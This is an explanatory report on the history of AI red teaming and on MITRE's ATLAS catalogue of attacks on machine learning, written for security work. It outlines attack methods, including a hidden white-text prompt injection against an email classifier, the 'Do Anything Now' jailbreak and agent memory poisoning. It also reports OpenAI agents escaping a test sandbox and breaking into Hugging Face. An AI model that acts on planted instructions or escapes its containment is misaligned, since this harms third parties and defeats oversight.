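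The team needs rules because it may be attacking live systems. Google's testers can attack only what its parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. They can't bribe, coerce or threaten anyone, and they never access real customer data, so they set up synthetic accounts to break into. They also log everything they do. Defenders use the log to tell the exercise from a real intrusion and, afterwards, to find out what they missed.

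Real intruders will use either a model or the server it runs on to get in, so the testers try both. When an attack on a model requires access to internal systems, Google's ordinary red team may break in first and then hand over to the AI specialists.

After an exercise, Google's testers write up the attack as a narrative for the people responsible for the system. Microsoft has described some of its exercises using terms from ATT&CK, such as "Valid Account", meaning the intruder logged in with working credentials. A security analyst who has never trained a model can follow most of a report written this way.

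The last step is to fix what the team found and test again. In the Microsoft podcast interview *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, Will Pearce, who led the company's AI red team in 2021, compared this to routine network security, where a team scans the network, ranks the vulnerabilities, patches them, and scans again the next month. Retesting has to go beyond the original attack because new attacks keep appearing. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, advise trying each new technique on systems the team has already tested.

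### An attack on a Microsoft cloud service

*Case Studies Page*, a collection published with the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, briefly describes an exercise against an internal service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The exercise was an attack on availability, meaning that its aim was to disrupt the service.

The testers gathered information about the model, then used a valid account to find the model file and the training data. With these, they worked offline, methodically searching for inputs that the model would get wrong. They achieved their goal by sending those inputs to the live service through an exposed programming interface.

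The offline stage gave the attackers a large advantage. Anyone who has the model file can develop a white-box attack with unlimited attempts, and the service's defenders see none of them because the live service receives only the finished inputs.

The exercise also shows how evasion can depend on ordinary intrusion. Sending a misleading input breaks no access rule, as Microsoft's catalogue had pointed out, but taking the model file normally does. Restricting who could read that file would have been much easier than making the model robust, and Fabian and Crisp make the same general point about locking down models. Restricting access would not have stopped every attacker, though. In two other exercises in the collection, the testers succeeded without the target's own file.

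| Target | What the testers used to develop the attack | Final attack |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Azure service | The target's own model file and training data | Misleading inputs sent through an exposed interface |
| Microsoft product for running AI on local devices | A publicly available version of the model | An image with changes too small for a person to notice |
| Commercial face-identification service | A substitute model built with open-source data | A physical patch that made the service give a chosen wrong answer |

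MITRE's AI red team carried out the face-identification exercise. A physical patch is harder to design than a set of altered pixels because the camera may see it from different angles and in different light. The testers therefore optimised their patch over many simulated transformations to find a pattern that worked well on average.

Microsoft didn't name the Azure service, explain what its model did or report how many of the inputs succeeded. It also didn't describe a repair or a retest. The record is decent evidence that these attacks worked on real systems inside a large company, but it doesn't show whether the company could fix the weaknesses they exploited.

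### Which company was first

In August 2023 Microsoft said it started its AI Red Team in 2018, but CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), which draws on an interview with Siva Kumar, gives 2019. Ray's article for Microsoft gives 2018 on the company's website and 2019 in a copy on the website of ABES, a Brazilian software association.

Siva Kumar described Microsoft's AI red team as the industry's first in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*. But in their 2020 interview study, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues had said that Facebook's was the first, citing only a paper about a collection of deepfake videos.

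People at Microsoft may have been attacking models before they had a separate team or a settled name for the work. The original record of the Azure exercise credits the Azure Red Team and the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team, but AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, later attributed it to "the Microsoft AI Red Team". If that is right, the work began in 2018, and Facebook could still have been the first to set up a team called an AI red team.

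### Microsoft's and Facebook's early targets

In 2021 Microsoft's team was part of the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group, in the company's cloud business. The group worked with product teams and with the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reported vulnerabilities. Pearce had previously broken into computer networks for a living, and some of his colleagues were experienced data scientists and machine-learning engineers.

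Pearce's team attacked models all over the company. In one test they altered receipts to commit expense fraud. Changing a 2 to a 3, for example, turns a $20 receipt into a $30 claim. Many systems of this kind pass a receipt to a person if the model's confidence is below some threshold, such as 90%, so the forger has to make the model misread the receipt with confidence above that threshold. The team also made language models produce racist remarks.

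Facebook had a more immediate problem, because its models decided which posts to remove and some users wanted to evade them. In February 2019, people on Instagram began covering nude photographs with grids or dots to defeat the nudity filter, according to Wired's *Facebook's 'Red Team' Hacks Its Own AI Programs* (2020). Engineers trained the filter on images with those patterns, but the users switched to other patterns. The engineers eventually got the problem under control by adding a second model that detected such patterns and painted over them to match the nearby pixels. This restored the original photograph only roughly, but well enough for the filter to work.

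Cristian Canton's red team at Facebook followed a 2018 internal contest. Shrivastava dates the team to 2019 and reports that it ran "risk-a-thons", in which hackers tried to get hate speech, nudity, misinformation and deepfakes past the company's filters. By 2023 Canton was an engineering lead for responsible AI at Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company. Harmful content was a natural target for Facebook's testers because the company used its models to catch it. Microsoft's team started with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its systems and took on harmful content later.

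### The Pentagon and Google

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was the Pentagon office that helped the US military use AI. By July 2021 it had formed a unit to collect and vet models from companies and open-source projects and distribute them across the Defense Department, as Wired reported in *The Pentagon Is Bolstering Its AI Systems by Hacking Itself*. A red team called the Test and Evaluation Group looked for weaknesses in these pretrained models, and a separate cybersecurity team examined the code and data.

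Wired gave a hypothetical example of what an AI red team might find. A model that recognises vehicles in satellite images could learn to rely on the colour of the ground around them, and an enemy could then hide a vehicle by changing its surroundings. The model might also fail without enemy interference if the army used it in a new landscape. The first case would belong in the table of attacks in Microsoft's catalogue and the second in the table of unintentional failures, although both result from the same flaw.

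Gregory Allen, the center's director of strategy and policy, thought the Pentagon could extend its strict rules on software security and reliability to machine learning. Tom Goldstein, who studies attacks on models at the University of Maryland, cautioned that nobody knew how to build a system that resists such attacks perfectly. These views are compatible if the rules require testing, but a rule against any known weaknesses would be very hard to meet. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, a co-author of the later workshop report on adversarial machine learning, welcomed the new team. He warned that models from private companies would be harder to secure because the military might not know how the companies had built them.

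Few other organisations had anything similar. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) reported that most AI red teams were in large industry and government laboratories and did not commonly share experience. Some experience spread when people changed jobs. Mikel Rodriguez helped lead AI red teams for the Defense Department and was MITRE's director of machine-learning research in 2020. He later led a combined attack and defence team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to *AI red teaming tradecraft*, by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues.

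Google first published information about its AI Red Team in July 2023, in Daniel Fabian's *Google's AI Red Team*. Shrivastava reports that the company had set it up as a separate team earlier that year. It worked closely with Google's ordinary red teams, which Fabian already ran, and added AI specialists. It also drew on attack research from DeepMind and intelligence from Mandiant, Google's threat-intelligence business.

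One of the team's main jobs was to test whether attacks from research papers worked on real products. Fabian and Crisp list six kinds of attack: prompt attacks, extraction of training data, backdoors, adversarial examples, poisoning and theft of the model. In a prompt attack, often called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process. For example, if an email service asks a model to label each message as phishing or legitimate, a phisher can add a paragraph in white text on a white background that tells the model to answer "legitimate". The recipient can't see the paragraph, and the phisher loses nothing if the trick fails.

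Fabian and Crisp nevertheless expected most attacks on AI systems to be ordinary cyberattacks. A thief who wants a competitor's model could trick one of the competitor's engineers with a fake email, move through the company's network and copy the model file.

### Counterfit

Pearce built Microsoft's best-known early tool, Counterfit, for his own use. Existing attack software came as programming libraries, many of which handled only one or two types of data, and he had to write a new script for every attack. Counterfit put attacks from libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack into one command-line program that worked on text, images and other inputs. It resembled tools that network testers already used, such as Metasploit.

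Microsoft announced Counterfit as a new open-source project on 3 May 2021, the date on a forum notice by JasonCohen1892 (2021), *AI security risk assessment using Counterfit*. Microsoft's 2023 account dates the release to 2020, a year too early. Pearce may have begun writing the program in 2020, since he joined Microsoft in late summer or autumn that year.

Microsoft's release post for Counterfit describes three uses. A red team can use it to evade or copy a particular model. A security department can run a standard set of attacks against many models, then repeat the scan after repairs to check for improvement. Counterfit also logs its attacks, and Pearce explained that it keeps every input and output. Many organisations kept no security logs for their models, so these records gave them data to build a detector from. Microsoft was also trying the tool on models still in development.

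When an interviewer asked how Counterfit helps to stop model theft, Pearce answered that "it doesn't", because it is a tool for attackers. He hoped that easier attacks would push organisations to build defences. He had no good answer to the worry that criminals would use it too, but said that attacking models was "not really on the radar of attackers" at the time. A scan that found no problems was weak evidence of security, since it showed only that a set of published attacks had failed with the settings the tester chose.

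### What changed with language models

Microsoft's team got access to GPT-4 before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Siva Kumar writes in SC Media that the team's tools, taxonomy of failures and processes suddenly stopped working, and that "in essence, we had to start all over again."

He doesn't explain the technical reasons, but some are easy to see. The attacks in the earlier examples search for a change that turns one label into another, and a program can check whether the label changed. A chatbot replies in free text, so someone has to decide whether the reply is harmful, which can depend on who is asking and why.

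Chatbots also don't give the same answer every time. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told CSO Online that an attack might work only once in 100 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a tester sees no success in $n$ attempts is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A tester who tries an attack ten times has a 90% chance of missing it if it works 1% of the time. After 100 attempts the chance is still 37%, and getting it below 5% takes about 300. Microsoft responded by running several rounds of testing within the same exercise and automating more of the work. It released a newer tool for this, PyRIT, in 2024. It also used language models to attack other language models.

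The team had to rethink who the attacker was. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states and other sophisticated intruders. Now he also had to imitate what his team calls "a teenager with a potty mouth", someone with no technical training and plenty of time to try odd prompts. The testers also began to act as ordinary users who meant no harm.

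Forough Poursabzi led another group at Microsoft that was already studying whether generative AI could do harm, either because someone intended it or because of flaws that developers had overlooked. Her group combined with Siva Kumar's security specialists, and the new team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. Before the release of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, dozens of security and responsible-AI experts spent hundreds of hours looking for problems. When the team finds a problem, a separate measurement group assesses how serious the threat is, and other staff then work on a remedy.

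A purely adversarial test would be too narrow, because AI systems can also cause harm when nobody attacks them. CSO Online describes how Air Canada's customer-service chatbot, without being attacked, invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer relied on the policy, and the airline ended up in court.

### Lessons from 100 products

In 2025 Microsoft's team published a paper on testing more than 100 generative AI products. It divides potential damage into security impacts, such as stolen data, and safety impacts, such as hate speech. An attacker can trigger either kind, and so can an ordinary user by accident. This is a change from the 2019 catalogue, which sorted failures first by whether there was an attacker.

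Siva Kumar wrote in his SC Media column that the team had found conventional security exploits still very effective. Simple attacks on language models were also more common than clever ones. Researchers had shown that an algorithm could generate a string of odd-looking text that bypassed a model's safeguards when added to a question. The team looked for such strings on forums where people share jailbreaks, including on Reddit, Discord and 4chan, and found none. The popular jailbreaks there were plain-language prompts such as "Do Anything Now". This suggests that much academic work focused on attacks that few people used, although skilled attackers may not post their best methods on public forums.

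He also reported that larger models were often easier to jailbreak than smaller ones. He attributed this to the training that makes large models good at following instructions, since a jailbreak is itself an instruction. He gave no figures, however, and Microsoft chose the products for its own business reasons. The pattern may not hold for later models.

The team could automate only part of its work. It needed specialists to judge, for instance, whether a model's answer about a biological weapon was dangerous. Testing for psychological harm was even harder, because testers had to realistically imitate a distressed person talking to a chatbot. Team members spoke 17 languages between them, which helped them find harms that tests in English would miss. Siva Kumar's last lesson was that the work would never be finished, because attackers adapt and the rules a system should follow change.

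### How the teams are organised in 2026

Microsoft still keeps its AI red team separate from its cybersecurity red team, but the two work together more closely than before. Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, told CSO Online that they do so because of agents, AI systems that can take actions such as processing refunds or querying databases. Agents combine the usual weaknesses of software with those of a language model. Bryan expects the separate label "AI red teaming" to become redundant eventually.

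Microsoft is also bringing in outsiders. In July 2026, its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced a network of specialists who can join exercises in areas the internal team doesn't cover, and unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories. The announcement lists "alignment failures" among the things red teaming now involves. Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios* also lists situations in which people lose control of an AI system.

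Google divides the work differently. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the AI Red Team's mission is to imitate people who attack Google's AI, while the Trust and Safety team has its own testers for abusive content. The two teams share their findings. Shrivastava reported in 2023 that Fabian's team also tested the chatbot Bard for offensive content, so the division may be less strict in practice.

Companies also rely on testers outside their permanent teams. OpenAI has used external red teamers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its internal preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Members of the public can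 also take part in some testing, such as a contest offering $300,000 for fooling AI agents, which Nusca (2026) describes in *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents*.

### The dispute over the term

By 2023 people were using "red teaming" for activities that had little in common, including the Azure exercise. OpenAI used the term for the work of Boru Gollo, a Kenyan lawyer it hired to look for stereotypes about Africans and Muslims in its models' answers. Meta used it for tests of its language model Llama 2 by 350 people, most of them from outside its internal team.

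At the DEF CON hacking conference that August, more than 2,000 people attacked eight companies' models. They found about 2,700 flaws in nearly 17,000 conversations. The flaws included models contradicting themselves, so the total can't be compared with a count of successful break-ins.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also defined AI red teaming broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". These could include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as the risk of misuse. Under the order's definition, the testing was "most often" done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods, so other kinds of testing could qualify.

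One objection to the term "red teaming" is that the public now learns very little from it. A company can truthfully say it has red-teamed a product after a month of determined attacks or an afternoon of typing offensive prompts. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) anticipated this problem, arguing that a laboratory's red team should increase public trust only to the extent that effective methods exist and the laboratory can show that it uses them. Microsoft's commitment to put every high-risk AI system through independent red teaming before deployment has the same weakness. Its AI Red Team is independent of the people who build the products but is still part of Microsoft, and the commitment doesn't specify how hard the testers must try or what they must find before Microsoft delays a release.

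Practitioners disagree about how broadly to use the term "red teaming". Fabian and Crisp reserve it for exercises in which testers play a particular attacker with a particular goal, from start to finish. They call the search for individual bad prompts "adversarial testing" and think product engineers should do it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) also stays close to the older meaning, treating AI red teaming as a specialised form of cyber red teaming. Microsoft defends the broad use, calling red teaming an "umbrella term" and arguing that one team looking at both security and harmful content gets a fuller picture of a product's risks.

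Practitioners largely accept the criticism that red teaming can't guarantee safety. Siva Kumar writes that "there are no foolproof systems", and Fabian and Crisp describe red teaming as one tool among several, alongside audits and quality assurance. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Shrivastava that the same is true of computers in general, and that all anyone can say is "we tried and we can't break it". A company that can't prove its system is safe should still disclose who tested it, for how long, with what access, and whether the problems they found were fixed. The 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government before release, but President Trump later revoked it and left standards largely to the industry.

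## The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and ATLAS

Microsoft's testers described their attack on the Azure service using terms from ATT&CK, the catalogue of intruders' behaviour that MITRE released in 2015. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue in the same form for attacks on machine learning. MITRE renamed it ATLAS in 2021. It partly provided the shared repository of attacks called for in the interview study.

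### How ATT&CK works

ATT&CK is laid out as a table. Each column is a tactic, meaning something an intruder wants to achieve at one stage of a break-in, such as getting into a network, staying there or taking data out. The entries in the column are techniques, the methods intruders use to achieve it. For example, tricking an employee with a fake email is one technique for getting into a network. An analyst can describe a whole break-in by listing the techniques the intruder used in each column.

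MITRE draws the entries from observed behaviour, and its records of the hacking groups and campaigns behind them are the evidence that intruders use these methods. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version released on 13 October 2026 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, with records of 178 groups and 57 campaigns.

Security analysts already knew ATT&CK well by 2020. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites an October 2020 survey by the University of California at Berkeley and the security company McAfee, which found that more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK in their security programmes. Much of the appeal is that everyone uses the same names, so two companies that have seen the same method can recognise it in each other's reports. A security team can also go down the columns and check which techniques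 its monitoring would catch. In June 2021 MITRE (2021) announced guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency on using ATT&CK to analyse and report threats.

### The matrix of October 2020

Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix on 22 October 2020. Eleven other organisations had worked on it: Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the universities of Toronto and Cardiff.

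The matrix was for security analysts, many of whom had told Microsoft's interviewers that attacks on models were a problem for the future. Microsoft stated, "We think that securing ML systems is an infosec [information security] problem." If the matrix looked like ATT&CK, analysts would not have to learn a new framework.

Analysts had little guidance besides the matrix, since their code scanners couldn't find weaknesses in a model's parameters. In TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020), Pin-Yu Chen, who contributed to the matrix for IBM, observed that traditional software security usually left out the machine-learning component. The matrix described what an attacker might be doing around a model, though it couldn't find weaknesses inside the model either.

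MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), a draft from three weeks before the release, explains how to read the table. The columns kept ATT&CK's terms but applied them to the machine-learning part of a network, so "reconnaissance" meant finding out about the model and "persistence" meant keeping a foothold in the system that ran it. White entries, such as logging in with a valid account, came directly from ATT&CK and applied to any computer system. Orange entries, such as working out misleading inputs offline, were new and specific to machine learning.

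The table mixed the two colours to reflect the attacks Microsoft and MITRE had examined. Some attackers used only conventional methods, some used only attacks on models, and others combined them. Microsoft had also learned from experience that attackers rarely steal a model for its own sake, and instead use the copy to work out how to evade the original.

The draft stated that it listed only known techniques, offered no settled defences and gave no way to rank the risks. MITRE has since filled some of these gaps. ATLAS had 26 defensive measures by September 2025 and 35 by August 2026, but it still doesn't estimate how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do to a particular company.

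### One case, column by column

In one of the early case studies, Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, attacked online translation services. They copied the services' models and used the copies to make the real ones mistranslate. The table below maps their attack to the columns of the current ATLAS and marks the steps that the companies running the services could have observed.

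| What the researchers did | Column | Visible to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Read published papers on how such services work | Reconnaissance | No |
| Gathered similar data and model designs | Resource Development | No |
| Sent sentences to the public services and collected the translations | AI Model Access | Yes |
| Trained a substitute model on the pairs of sentences | AI Attack Staging | No |
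| Used the substitute to find inputs that cause errors | AI Attack Staging | No |
| Entered those inputs into the real services | Impact | Yes |

According to the *Case Studies Page*, the final inputs made the Google Translate and Systran websites change particular words, produce vulgar text and drop sentences. Researchers did this as a demonstration, but the systems were real and had paying customers.

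Listing the attack's steps shows defenders where to look. Four of the six steps took place away from the services, and the other two used requests that any member of the public could make, so stricter passwords would not have helped. The provider's best chance was to notice the unusual volume or pattern of queries while the researchers were collecting translations, because by the last step the researchers already knew which inputs would work. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) similarly warns that some techniques in the staging column are hard to counter because attackers can carry them out offline.

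### Who carried out the early attacks

Microsoft described the matrix as "grounded in real attacks on ML systems". Most of the attacks targeted real systems, but few of the attackers were criminals. An early version of the matrix's collection of attacks has eleven cases.

| Case | Who did it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Researcher | Got into a face-recognition company's private code through a badly configured login |
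| GPT-2 | Researchers | Rebuilt an OpenAI language model from public documents |
| Proofpoint | Researchers | Copied an email filter and used the copy to get past it |
| Translation services | Researchers | Copied the models and caused mistranslations |
| Cylance | Researchers | Disguised malicious software as harmless to an antivirus model |
| Azure service | Red team | Disrupted an internal Microsoft service |
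| Microsoft product for local devices | Red team | Fooled an image model |
| Face identification | Red team | Fooled a commercial service with a physical patch |
| Tay | Hostile users | Taught a chatbot to post offensive messages |
| VirusTotal | Unknown person | Uploaded many variants of one piece of ransomware, which distorted how security products classified it |
| Camera hijack | Impostors | Fed fabricated video to a face-recognition check |

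Researchers or red teams carried out eight of the eleven attacks, and outsiders with apparently hostile aims carried out three. In the September draft, only one of the six finished cases, Tay, involved hostile outsiders.

The three hostile cases aren't equally strong. Nobody doubts what happened to Tay. In the VirusTotal case, McAfee's researchers concluded that someone had generated the variants with a tool, but the case study gives no identity or motive, and most of the files wouldn't run. It could have been an experiment. In the camera case, the impostors bought photographs and identity details, turned the photographs into video, and used a doctored phone to pass it off as a live camera feed. The main trick was tampering with the phone, and the case study lists no published source.

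Some of the researchers' cases also fit the collection only loosely. According to the Clearview entry, the intruder used no adversarial machine learning. The GPT-2 group gathered data like OpenAI's and adapted another public model, without accessing OpenAI's systems. That seems to fall outside the collection's rule that new cases should involve an attack on a commercial system in use.

These cases show that competent people could break deployed models, but they are poor evidence of how often malicious attackers tried. Readers could easily miss the difference. Dark Reading's report on the release attributed the Clearview break-in to "an attacker", although the case study credits a named security researcher. Retellings can also change the technical details. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS*, a guide for security analysts, says the Azure testers rebuilt the model from its answers to queries,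 but in the original account they found the model file. The two methods call for quite different defences.

MITRE lists three sources of evidence for *ATLAS*: real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and "the state of the possible from academic research".

### Gartner's forecast and the case for urgency

Microsoft's announcement also included an October 2019 prediction by the research firm Gartner that through 2022, 30% of "all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial samples to attack AI-powered systems. Microsoft quoted this accurately, but MITRE's September draft left out the word "AI" and gave the figure as 30% of cyberattacks. Bill Eidson repeated that version on MITRE's website the following year, in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*.

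Leaving out the word "AI" greatly enlarges the forecast. If there were a million cyberattacks, of which a thousand were AI cyberattacks, Gartner's forecast would amount to 300 attacks of these kinds and MITRE's version to 300,000.

MITRE's version isn't credible. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) counts 15 case studies in ATLAS a year after the release, and security companies were among the contributors. The catalogue is not a complete count of attacks, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about them. But if nearly a third of all cyberattacks had been of these kinds, McAfee and the other contributors would presumably have had far more to report.

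The original forecast is hard to test because "AI cyberattacks" is ambiguous. If the term means attacks on AI systems, 30% looks low, because poisoning, theft and adversarial samples cover much of what an attacker can do to a model, but 30% looks high if the term also includes criminals using AI against ordinary targets. Under either meaning, calculating the share would require a count of all AI cyberattacks. The closest check is the 2022 survey of practitioners, in which five of the 24 reported incidents (21%) fell under adversarial machine learning, but the survey didn't measure the share that Gartner forecast. The forecast also didn't specify the number of attacks, so three out of ten would have satisfied it.

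The rest of the evidence was thin too. Microsoft reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years but published no figures. Its two examples were a CVE identifier and a vulnerability notice, which record weaknesses rather than attacks. The September draft stated that systems at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all been "tricked, evaded, or misled". For Amazon and Tesla, it linked to articles about possible attacks, such as using stickers on a road to steer a car into oncoming traffic. Eidson's article later described the systems of Google, Amazon and Tesla as having been "compromised".

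In an interview that MITRE published about the matrix, Charles Clancy, who ran MITRE Labs, said that the risks of AI were often overstated and that adversaries did not typically go for AI first. He recalled a saying in the power industry that the most dangerous adversaries of the electric grid are squirrels. His colleague Mikel Rodriguez gave a better reason to act early, one that didn't depend on a wave of attacks already being under way. He said that engineers in the late 1980s had concentrated on making the internet work and left security for later, with serious consequences, and he thought there was still time to avoid repeating this with AI.

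### From the matrix to ATLAS

In spring 2021 MITRE and Microsoft released a second version with several new contributors, including McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Citadel AI. They renamed it ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). Christina Liaghati of MITRE told Eidson that the matrix "needed a stronger name to foster even more community adoption". The ATLAS website opened in June, and MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) lists its contents as 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE had imported 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK.

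The 2020 matrix was a document with a picture of a table. On the new site, readers could move between a technique and the cases that involved it, and from October 2021 each technique's page showed how attackers had used it in those cases, which made the evidence much easier to check.

Control also shifted towards MITRE. The September 2020 draft listed Ram Shankar Siva Kumar at Microsoft as the contact for questions and editable copies. ATLAS carries MITRE's name and copyright, though anyone can use it for free and download the data. Microsoft stayed involved. Siva Kumar told Eidson that his group had automated parts of ATLAS to assess Microsoft's own systems, using a tool it had just made public, presumably Counterfit.

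ATLAS has grown steadily since then, and fastest in the past year or so. The 2025 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the May 2026 figures come from CyberDefenders.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 57 |

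In August 2026 EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gave the same totals, counting techniques and sub-techniques together as 170.

The matrix's columns have changed, although the number of tactics looks stable. Ten of the current sixteen date from January 2022, according to MITRE's data file, when MITRE seems to have replaced the imported columns with versions rewritten for AI. It later added four more from ATT&CK: stealing passwords and gaining extra permissions in October 2023, controlling compromised systems in April 2024, and moving through a network in October 2025. The only columns without an ATT&CK counterpart are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, the two used in the translation example, and both date from 2021. So most of what is new in ATLAS is in its techniques, and the stages of an attack are still largely those of an ordinary break-in.

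In September 2025 MITRE began publishing a maturity rating for each technique. "Feasible" means researchers have shown that it works, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. The early collection mixed demonstrations with hostile attacks, and only a line of text distinguished them. Readers can now filter for the techniques that real attackers have used.

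The ratings measure recorded evidence, not difficulty. In the 2026 data, searching for a company's papers in preprint repositories is rated "demonstrated", while searching for them in journals is rated only "feasible". Attackers surely find both equally easy, so the difference probably means only that someone has written up a case involving preprints.

### Generative AI, agents and incident sharing

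The techniques of 2020 mostly concerned models that return a label or a score. MITRE now marks many entries as applying to predictive, generative or agentic AI. Much of the recent work concerns agents, which an attacker may be able to trick into taking harmful actions, whereas a fooled classifier only returns a wrong answer.

The September 2025 release added fifteen techniques and sub-techniques, which MITRE developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. They include planting text in an agent's memory to affect later conversations, changing the agent's configuration, finding out which tools it can use, and taking data out through those tools. Zenity argues that older threat models were designed for software that relies on a person to start each task, so they don't fully account for software that runs continuously and looks up data for itself. Zenity has a commercial interest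 in this argument, but it is technically sound.

In early 2026 MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work without continuous supervision. Its researchers matched attacks on the agent to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the order of the steps, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that many attacks rely on. Recording attacks as sequences is useful because a defender who blocks one of these shared steps stops several attacks at once.

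Many recent additions to ATLAS came from Secure AI, a project MITRE started in 2024. Its sixteen member organisations include Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Siemens and Verizon Business. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. The project also produced software for rehearsing attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots, but MITRE had not released it to the public as of May 2026.

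Sharing incidents was part of the plan from the start. Clancy argued in 2020 that companies would pool information about real attacks only if a neutral party collected it and protected their privacy, as MITRE already did with airline safety data. The July 2022 workshop found that such a forum was still missing. MITRE has since made it easier to submit cases, and Secure AI helped produce the first "Rapid Response Report", a format for analysing a new incident quickly. After nearly six years, there were 57 public case studies, an unknown number of them demonstrations. Members may share more in private, so the public count is only a rough measure of whether Clancy's plan worked.

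It is also unclear how widely security teams use ATLAS, because there is no survey of it like the one that put the use of ATT&CK above 80%. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, places it under "Assess", the label for technology worth exploring. Thoughtworks values ATLAS mainly as a shared vocabulary, having seen teams without one overlook risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise.

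The boundary between ATLAS and ATT&CK is becoming less clear. The 2020 draft noted that the matrix was "not yet part of" ATT&CK, and ATLAS remains separate. But the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added its own AI techniques and a campaign in which intruders used AI to break into Mexican government systems, so analysts who don't use ATLAS will now come across some of this material.

### Harm without an outside attacker

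MITRE defines all sixteen ATLAS tactics by what "the adversary" is doing, so the table has no column for a model that does harm when nobody is attacking it.

The entries on agents also describe the acts of an adversary, even where the same damage could easily happen by accident. In MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an adversary uses an agent's tools to destroy files. An agent that misunderstood an instruction could delete the same files with the same tool, but that would not match the definition. *Local AI Agent* covers agents that can run commands and manage passwords on someone's computer, and the danger it describes begins when an adversary takes control. In *AI Agent*, intruders use an agent already on the victim's system to pass on their commands.

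An incident in July 2026 fell on both sides of this line. During a test, OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, and not malicious goals of the model's own. Hugging Face's analysts could describe the break-in with ATT&CK much as they would any other. But OpenAI needed to explain why its agents had attacked another company without any outsider directing them, and ATLAS had no entry for that.

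## Treating model flaws as software vulnerabilities

ATLAS gives defenders shared names for what attackers do, but it doesn't record which products are flawed or who has to repair them. Security staff track this for ordinary software with the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which gives each publicly known flaw a serial number. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* what would happen if flaws in machine learning got these numbers too. They worked at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, a centre that helps researchers and software makers deal with newly discovered flaws.

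### The routine for an ordinary flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that an overlong request crashes a web server. The researcher reports it to the server's maker, whose staff confirm the problem and decide how urgent it is. Engineers then analyse the crash, trace it to a line of code and write a patch. If other companies ship the same code, the maker or a centre like CERT/CC coordinates with them so that everyone has a patch ready. They then disclose the flaw publicly, and administrators respond by finding the affected machines and installing the patch. An administrator who can't patch a machine can mitigate the flaw, for example by disconnecting the machine from the internet.

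Everyone involved in handling a software flaw refers to it by its CVE identifier. MITRE runs the system, and by 2020 it had authorised about 120 organisations to assign identifiers. The first identifiers date from 1999, and about 140,000 existed by August 2020. A scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can look up that version and report CVE-2017-9788. NIST's National Vulnerability Database lists only flaws that have an identifier. US rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, but people usually take "known" to mean "in that database", so an agency may never act on a flaw without an identifier.

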